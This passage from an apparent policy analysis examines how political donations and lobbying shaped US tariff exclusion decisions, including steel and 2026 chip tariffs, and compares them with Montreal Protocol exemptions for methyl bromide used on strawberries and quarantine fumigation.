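Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether political connections affected USTR's decisions. They matched requests to publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries, which left 7,015 requests with complete data. USTR had approved 14.6 per cent of these. For the 2016 election cycle, they recorded each company's lobbying spending and the donations of its political action committee, a fund through which employees give to candidates. Companies made these payments before they knew about the tariffs, so they could not have been trying to win exclusions.

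They then estimated how the chance of approval varied with each sum relative to the company's assets. They compared requests on the same tariff list, in the same industry and in the same broad product category, and adjusted for the company's size, profitability and investment. An increase of one standard deviation in donations to Republicans, who held the presidency, raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points, and an increase of one standard deviation in lobbying spending raised it by 2.15 points.

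For a company with average donations and lobbying, the three effects are about +1.3, −1.0 and +1.1 percentage points, which add up to 1.34 before rounding. Over 7,015 requests, that makes 94 extra approvals, so Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending USTR would have approved 928 requests instead of 1,022. The net figure understates the distortion because the exclusions that Democratic donors lost partly offset those that Republican donors gained.

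The donation result is the most damaging to the process because a donation to a senator two years earlier gives officials no useful information about a product, whereas lobbying may. Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents. They checked whether firms in Republican states, industries that usually give to Republicans or companies with many employees explained the result, and none did. The lobbying result was weaker because it was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies within the same state.

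There are still reasons for caution. The average company in the sample filed about 19 requests, so the 7,015 requests came from only about 360 companies, and donations vary by company, not by request. The product categories were broad, so two companies in the same category could import quite different goods. Fotak and colleagues could not observe private contacts and studied only one administration.

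One of their results also contradicts their own data. They report that goods linked to Made in China 2025 were 67 percentage points less likely to win approval, and that USTR almost never approved them. But their summary statistics show that these goods made up 62 per cent of approved requests and only 35 per cent of rejected ones. The donation estimates barely change when the Made in China 2025 variable is left out, so they may hold despite the error. The claim that the stated criteria mattered more than politics is less secure, since it rests mainly on that variable.

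Their estimate that an exclusion was worth $51 million to the median company, based on share price movements around each decision, also looks too high. *Exclusions for Sale?* (Xie, 2025) summarises research by the economists Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li, who calculated that the exclusions cost the government $12.6 billion a year in revenue. That is less than $2 million a year for each of the roughly 6,800 approvals, and importers of the same product shared it. Companies often received several decisions at about the same time, which may have inflated the share-price estimate.

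### Whether lobbying worked, and for whom

Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, measured lobbying more directly by reading thousands of lobbying reports from 2018 to 2020 to find companies that had lobbied specifically on these tariffs. They compared these companies with the other applicants across all 52,746 requests and found that lobbying raised the chance of approval by 10 to 16 percentage points, roughly doubling it.

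The benefit of lobbying went almost entirely to larger companies. Lobbying added about 4 points for small companies, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but 40 for large companies and 45 for very large ones. Owning a subsidiary in China removed the advantage. In a wider sample that included service companies, the gains were smaller but followed the same pattern. Eldes and colleagues think USTR wanted to limit the number of exclusions while protecting American jobs and output, and so gave preference to companies that mattered more to the economy. If so, lobbying could have helped large companies just by drawing attention to their requests, without winning them special favours.

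Eldes and colleagues found no sign that lobbying worked better for companies that gave to Republicans, which seems to conflict with Fotak and colleagues' conclusion. The difference may come from the samples, because most applicants were private companies, which Fotak and colleagues left out. The two teams also asked different questions, since Fotak and colleagues tested whether donors did better, while Eldes and colleagues tested whether donations made lobbying more effective.

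Other research is just as divided. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg (2024), in *Section 301 and politics*, found that approvals rose with the Republican share of the vote in the applicant's county. Swenson (2025), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade War Tariff Exemptions on U.S. Trade*, found that decisions were consistent with the official criteria, because USTR approved fewer exclusions for goods companies could buy elsewhere. Both findings can be true if officials applied the criteria in clear cases and could show favouritism in the rest.

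Companies in these studies chose whether to lobby, and they probably lobbied hardest for the requests they had the best reasons to make, which might have succeeded anyway. Chor, Grant and Li address this problem best. They found that lobbying on trade was associated with success only after the government announced the tariffs, and that lobbying on other subjects made no difference. Requests from companies that lobbied also took longer to decide, and USTR was less likely to reject them for lack of information. This suggests that lobbying got companies closer attention as well as, or instead of, favours.

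### The steel process as a comparison

Fotak and colleagues ran the same test on 14,671 steel and aluminium requests and found no effect of donations or lobbying. They attribute this to the public objections and the inspector general's oversight. Among the 163,522 steel requests that companies filed between June 2019 and January 2021, lobbying was associated with a lower chance of approval, but requests to import from politically friendly countries were more likely to be approved.

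That does not show that the steel process was free of improper influence. Fotak and colleagues measured applicants' political spending, but the inspector general's most specific complaints concerned objectors. The Fotak model also counts objections among the stated criteria, so if a producer blocked a request by objecting, the process would appear to have worked properly. The steel process gave an advantage to the few companies that could block applicants, whereas USTR's process favoured some of the applicants themselves. Commerce also approved nearly 89 per cent of the requests in the Fotak sample, well above the two-thirds GAO found, so there were few refusals to explain.

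### Whether exclusions raised the tariff

A government that can exempt the companies a tariff would hurt most may set a higher tariff on everyone else. Chor, Grant and Li built a model of this choice and fitted it to the tariffs on Chinese goods. In the model, officials cannot tell which users of a product depend on China, and exclusion requests help them find out. The model's average tariff is 21.5 per cent with exclusions and 20.7 per cent without. Xie reports that tariffs with exclusions cost the country $14.4 billion, 21 per cent more than the $11.9 billion cost of tariffs without them.

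This is the most direct numerical support for uniform rules in any of the cases, but the damage comes from the government's choice of rate, whereas uniform-tariff models emphasise lobbying. The history of the third list is at least consistent with this explanation. USTR offered no exclusions while the tariff on that list was 10 per cent, and opened an exclusion process only after raising it to 25 per cent. But companies also had more reason to demand exclusions at the higher rate, so the order of events does not show which decision led to the other.

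In Yan's model, by contrast, lobbying reduces the country's losses by about 18 per cent. Companies know more than officials about the harm a tariff would do, and paying for lobbying makes their warnings credible. With lobbying, the average tariff is 20.7 per cent rather than 24.3 per cent, and the approval rate is 7.9 per cent rather than 4.8 per cent. This does not directly contradict Chor, Grant and Li, who remove the exclusion process itself, whereas Yan keeps the process and removes only the lobbying. The weakest part of Yan's account is its explanation for the lower tariff, that the government holds the rate down to spare companies the cost of lobbying. There is little sign that the administration thought that way in 2018.

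### The closure of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump announced a 25 per cent tariff on steel and aluminium "without exceptions or exemptions". His proclamations ended the special terms that Canada, Mexico, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and several other partners had negotiated, and barred Commerce from considering any new exclusion requests. Companies could keep using the exclusions they already had until these expired or the approved quantity ran out, but the general exclusions ended on 12 March, when the new tariffs took effect.

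On the same day, Trump said he would give "great consideration" to exempting Australia, whose prime minister had just called him. Australia did not get an exemption, but the uniform rule soon had other exemptions, and lobbyists turned to new targets.

Companies could still lobby over which products the tariff covered. The proclamations required Commerce to set up an "inclusion" process, through which American producers could ask it to extend the tariff to more goods containing steel or aluminium. BIS opened the process to requests three times a year, and in August 2025 Commerce added 407 product categories. Producers now made the requests and metal users objected, the reverse of the old exclusion process. A company that makes a particular machine part shares the gains from a tariff on that part with few others, so free riding does little to discourage it from asking for one.

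Some countries negotiated lower rates. Britain kept the 25 per cent rate when Trump doubled the metal tariffs to 50 per cent in June. Japan, South Korea and the European Union obtained a 15 per cent rate on cars instead of the general 25 per cent. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised $350 billion.

The administration also exempted products from the country-by-country tariffs that Trump had announced in April 2025 under an emergency powers law. It exempted smartphones and computers on 11 April, nine days after the announcement. The Washington Post reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had spoken to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about iPhone prices. The administration exempted beef, coffee and bananas in November, as voters complained about the cost of food. Nobody had to file a form or meet a published test for these exemptions.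 In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not authorise the tariffs. The metal tariffs, which rest on a different law, stayed in place.

USTR extended 178 older exclusions from the tariffs on Chinese goods until 10 November 2026, as part of the trade truce with Beijing. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Washington's $70 Billion in Lost Protection* estimates that the official tariff schedule implied a rate of 62 per cent on Chinese goods in the year after April 2025, while the government collected 38 per cent. The coalition campaigns for tariffs, so it has an interest in a large gap. It attributes the gap to delayed payments and weak enforcement as well as exclusions. The rate a company paid still depended heavily on what it imported and how.

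Lobbying totals cannot show whether the closure reduced lobbying, because much else changed at the same time. *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026) reports that the average US tariff rose from 2.4 to 9.6 per cent in 2025, the highest level in eighty years. Each exemption therefore became more valuable. The closure ended a large amount of paperwork, but it also removed the public record that had made it possible to measure favouritism, while the president and a few senior officials continued to grant relief.

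### The chip tariff of January 2026

On 14 January 2026 Trump used Section 232 again, this time to put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips. The proclamation covers chips in two bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second;
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second.

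Nvidia's H200 falls in the first band and AMD's MI325X in the second. The administration fitted these limits to individual products even more closely than BIS had in its export rule of the same week.

The proclamation then exempts chips for almost every use inside the United States. The only reason it gives for all of these exemptions is that the imports help build up the American technology supply chain and the domestic manufacture of products containing chips. The second column of the table therefore gives the likely purpose of each exemption.

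| Exempt use in the United States | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| Data centres | Avoid raising costs for American cloud companies and AI developers, the main buyers |
| Repairs and replacements | Keep existing systems running |
| Research and development | Protect universities and company laboratories |
| Start-ups | Spare firms that can least afford a surcharge |
| Consumer uses outside data centres | Keep the tariff off household products |
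| Civil industrial uses outside data centres | Protect manufacturers that build chips into their equipment |
| Public-sector uses | Avoid taxing the government's own purchases |
| Other uses that the Commerce Secretary approves | Cover cases that officials did not foresee |

Some of these exemptions matter little for now, because few households or factories would buy an H200. They may matter more if the administration carries out its plan for a broader chip tariff, which could offer relief to companies that invest in American production.

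Because of the exemptions, the tariff applies mainly to chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign buyers, such as the H200s sold to China, on which the government takes 25 per cent. The proclamation exempted American cloud companies from the start, so they had no need to campaign for relief.

Customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a chip where its buyer will use it, so they rely on the importer's declaration, as BIS does with recommender systems. The last exemption in the table lets a company ask the Commerce Secretary to add a use that is not on the list, which restores the kind of discretion that Trump had abolished for steel eleven months earlier.

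## Exemptions from the international ban on methyl bromide

American strawberry growers who wanted to keep using the pesticide methyl bromide after 2005 had to persuade their own government, as companies seeking tariff exclusions did, and also get the consent of the other countries in an international treaty every year. Their exemption had shrunk to zero by 2017. The ban also exempts methyl bromide used to treat traded goods against pests, and this use needs no other country's consent. Countries still use about 8,000 tonnes a year under this exemption.

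### The pesticide and the phase-out

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds and the organisms that cause plant disease. Growers put it into the soil before planting, and fumigation companies use it on logs, stored food and flour mills. It is very toxic to people. Some of it escapes into the upper atmosphere, where it destroys ozone.

Governments are phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals such as methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2H*, the treaty's text on methyl bromide, froze richer countries' consumption at its 1991 level from 1995. It then required cuts of 25 per cent by 1999, 50 per cent by 2001 and 70 per cent by 2003. From 2005 the limit was zero, except for uses that the member countries agreed were critical. Developing countries had until 2015 to reach zero, with the same exception. The treaty defines consumption as production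 plus imports minus exports, so the limits did not prevent the use of old stock.

### How a critical use won approval

The member countries set the test for a critical use in 1997, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. An American request went through five steps.

1. Growers applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).
2. The US government chose which uses to nominate, and in what quantities. It had to determine that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market, and that the users had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment.
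3. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, an international group of experts, reviewed the nomination. It works under the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). It considered whether alternatives existed, whether users had cut their use and emissions as far as they could, whether existing stocks would do, and whether the country was researching substitutes. It could recommend the full amount, a smaller one or none.
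4. All the member countries decided at their yearly meeting and published the quantities by country and crop. The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) shows how fine the detail was: that July they allowed the United States 436.665 tonnes for peppers grown in fields and Canada 2.057 tonnes for pasta factories.
5. The EPA issued a rule permitting the production and import of that amount.

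According to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a round of exemptions could take three years. Under the decision, the experts were to review every part of the test except market disruption, which the requesting government was to judge itself.

### Requested and approved quantities

The next table shows tonnes for every second year. The critical-use columns come from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) and include developing countries from 2015 onward. The last column shows use under the separate exemption for quarantine and shipping. Its figures from 2011 onward come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), and the earlier ones are a rough average from the Ozone Secretariat (2023).

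| Year | US critical use requested | US critical use approved | World critical use requested | World critical use approved | World quarantine and pre-shipment use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 18,704 | 16,050 | about 10,000 |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 10,678 | 9,161 | about 10,000 |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 6,244 | 5,255 | about 10,000 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 9,700 |
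| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 741 | 611 | 9,824 |
| 2015 | 377 | 377 | 917 | 745 | 8,174 |
| 2017 | 3 | 0 | 341 | 290 | 9,899 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 147 | 117 | 8,993 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 70 | 10,573 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 53 | 7,973 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8,003 (in 2024) |

The United States' share of the approved total rose from 60 per cent for 2005 to about 90 per cent by 2013, because other countries gave up their exemptions sooner. The European Union had 4,393 tonnes for 2005 and none from 2009. Over the whole period the member countries approved about 88 per cent of what the United States asked for.

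The last exemption, for 2025, let Canada use 2.85 tonnes at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, where the provincial government did not allow the other fumigants because of concerns about groundwater. No country asked for an exemption in 2026.

### The strawberry growers' campaign

California's strawberry growers were the most prominent campaigners for exemptions. About 600 growers, shippers and processors belonged to the California Strawberry Commission. California law lets the commission charge all of them, and Olson thought large groups usually need this kind of compulsion. No grower could therefore leave the others to pay for the campaign, even though an exemption for California strawberries was open to every grower in the state.

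The commission spent more than $8 million on research into alternatives between 1992 and 2005 while also lobbying. *California Strawberry Commission goes to bat for methyl bromide*, a 2005 report in the trade paper The Produce News, credits lobbying by the commission "and others" with preventing a complete phase-out that year. The commission, the state's Farm Bureau and the fumigation company TriCal also belonged to a group that wanted to keep methyl bromide in use in California, according to CorpWatch's *Assorted and Sundry Barons*, a list compiled by activists.

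The growers had support in Congress. Two years before the ban, a member told a U.S. House hearing that the administration was doing nothing for farmers and that this "cannot, and will not, be tolerated". The commission's Rodger Wasson testified at the House Agriculture Committee's *Review the Methyl Bromide Critical Use Exemption* (2005). A year later, another House subcommittee held a hearing on whether the exemption process served American interests. The EPA (2006) told it that the process protected public health and met growers' critical needs.

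Farm groups thought the process was too strict. The American Farm Bureau Federation complained to Congress that it was not "objective, transparent or science-based" and had cut American requests for both 2005 and 2006, according to SeedQuest (2005).

### The dispute over the early American requests

Environmental groups objected most to the 9,553 tonnes approved for 2005, the first year of the ban. This was 37 per cent of American consumption in 1991, while the treaty's limit for the two previous years had been 30 per cent. The United States was therefore allowed to consume more in 2005 than in the year before the ban. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, who had run the EPA's ozone programmes in the 1990s, told the Bangor Daily News that the treaty's drafters had not intended this.

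In its defence, the US government told the committee that the member countries had wanted to phase out methyl bromide "and not agriculture". It argued that the treaty's exemption for other ozone-depleting chemicals has a different test and should not guide how the committee judged farmers.

Adding new supply despite large stocks is harder to defend. The 1997 decision allowed new production for critical uses only if existing stocks were insufficient. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004 and 9,974 tonnes in 2005, both more than the whole exemption for 2005, yet the country produced or imported another 7,613 tonnes for critical uses that year. TEAP notes that private companies own such stocks and may not make them available to critical users, and that some are for exempt uses such as quarantine. These limits could justify some new production, but probably not so much.

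American users also needed less than their government had asked for. They used 7,170 tonnes under the exemption in 2005, three-quarters of the approved amount. European users used only 58 per cent of theirs. Like the steel importers who asked for larger exclusions than they could use, these governments had little reason to request less.

Some critics think the exemption process came to serve the industry it was supposed to restrain. The sociologists DuPuis and Gareau argued in 2008 that the technical committee focused on market disruption and effects on industry, when it should have weighed growers' costs against the harm to health and the environment. *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions*, a study of California strawberries, summarises their criticism. DuPuis and Gareau had a point, because the test for exemptions considered harm from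 the alternatives but not whether a crop was worth the damage methyl bromide did.

I think the growers influenced the American government more than they influenced the committee. The same committee reviewed European requests under the same test, and Europe stopped making them nine years before the United States did. The committee usually reduced American requests, but it could not make the government submit smaller ones.

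Growers' predictions of heavy losses also proved inaccurate. *Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012) compared the forecasts for California strawberries with results after 2004 and found that acreage, yields and revenues rose while methyl bromide use fell. Growers still had some methyl bromide, so the study cannot show how they would have managed under an immediate ban, but it suggests that the early requests overstated the need.

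Lobbying does not explain all of the later delay. The EPA and California had both registered a substitute, methyl iodide, and the member countries had counted on it when they decided how much methyl bromide strawberry growers needed. The manufacturer then withdrew it. In October 2012 California's agriculture department and environmental agency cited the withdrawal in a letter asking the EPA to keep nominating strawberries for exemptions (CDFA and CalEPA, 2012). By 2016 only California strawberries and dry-cured pork still had American exemptions.

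### The quarantine and pre-shipment exemption

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/11* defines quarantine treatments as those that keep foreign pests out of a country or bring them under official control. Pre-shipment treatments fumigate goods shortly before export to meet official requirements, where no quarantine pest is involved. Article 2H does not count methyl bromide used for either purpose toward a country's consumption. The exemption has no quantity limit, test for alternatives or yearly decision. Governments only have to report how much they use.

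A government's own classification can therefore decide whether it has broken the treaty. Sri Lanka first reported ordinary consumption of methyl bromide for 2024, when its limit was zero. It then corrected the report to confirm that all the methyl bromide, about 57 tonnes, had been for quarantine and pre-shipment, which put it back in compliance. The correction may well have been accurate, but the treaty does not review these uses as it does those for strawberries.

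Countries reported about 140,500 tonnes of quarantine and pre-shipment use between 2010 and 2024. That is more than twice the roughly 62,000 tonnes of critical use that the member countries approved in the 21 years from 2005 to 2025.

The quarantine exemption also covers some farmland. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation (2024) reports that certain soil fumigations would continue under it after the strawberry exemption expired at the end of 2016. California growers used about 2.7 million pounds (1,225 tonnes) of methyl bromide on fields in 2015, when the critical-use exemption for the whole country was 377 tonnes. The other 850 tonnes or so must have come from the quarantine exemption or from old stocks.

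### Why only one exemption shrank

Users may have relabelled critical uses as quarantine, and California's figures show that this could happen. But relabelling cannot be the main explanation, because critical use fell by 16,000 tonnes after 2005 and quarantine use did not rise.

Alternatives were probably easier to find for farming than for quarantine. The committee asked whether an alternative controlled pests well enough to keep a crop in production and up to market standards. A quarantine treatment often has to do much better, because a few surviving insects can establish a pest in a new country. One common standard is to kill all but 32 insects in a million.

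But this does not explain pre-shipment use. TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026) estimates pre-shipment use at about 3,000 tonnes a year and finds that effective alternatives, including heat, cold and phosphine gas, exist for virtually all of it. Under the critical-use test, most of it would have had to stop.

Plant-health rules are a better explanation, because the importing country decides which treatments it will accept. A cheaper gas is useless to an exporter if officials at the destination turn the cargo away. For example, New Zealand's exporters of logs to China now strip the bark from logs carried on deck and treat those in the hold with phosphine, which China accepts. TEAP (2026) estimates that the phosphine treatment already replaces some 2,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year. New Zealand's own reported use fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 27 in 2024. Japan reduced its use partly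 by removing pests from its quarantine list, so that fewer cargoes needed fumigation. China has almost entirely replaced methyl bromide with heat for treating wooden packaging, cutting that use from about 300 tonnes a year to 2.

Countries can reduce their quarantine and pre-shipment use without a cap, but nothing stops others from increasing theirs. Between 2010 and 2024, China, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan together cut their use by 1,907 tonnes a year, while India and Pakistan increased theirs by 1,903. Under the critical-use system, by contrast, countries agreed to avoid increases from one request to the next, and the committee judged each new request against the last approved amount.

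Although the total held steady, fumigation per tonne traded may have fallen, because world trade in farm goods grew over the same period, according to NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization. The fall in critical use, however, overstates how quickly farmers changed their methods, since some were still drawing on stocks from before the ban.

The procedure mattered because it put the burden of proof on the user. Strawberry growers had to make their case every year, and anyone could compare the figures with the previous year's. Exporters and fumigation companies never had to campaign to keep the quarantine exemption, so it is hard to judge how much they value it from the lack of a visible campaign. Many governments also want to keep it so they can protect their farms and forests from foreign pests.

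TEAP suggested in July 2026 that member countries consider limiting the pre-shipment exemption. It reported that the amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere had stopped falling because quarantine and pre-shipment use continued. Any limit would need the agreement of the countries that use the exemption, ten of which account for 88 per cent of that use.
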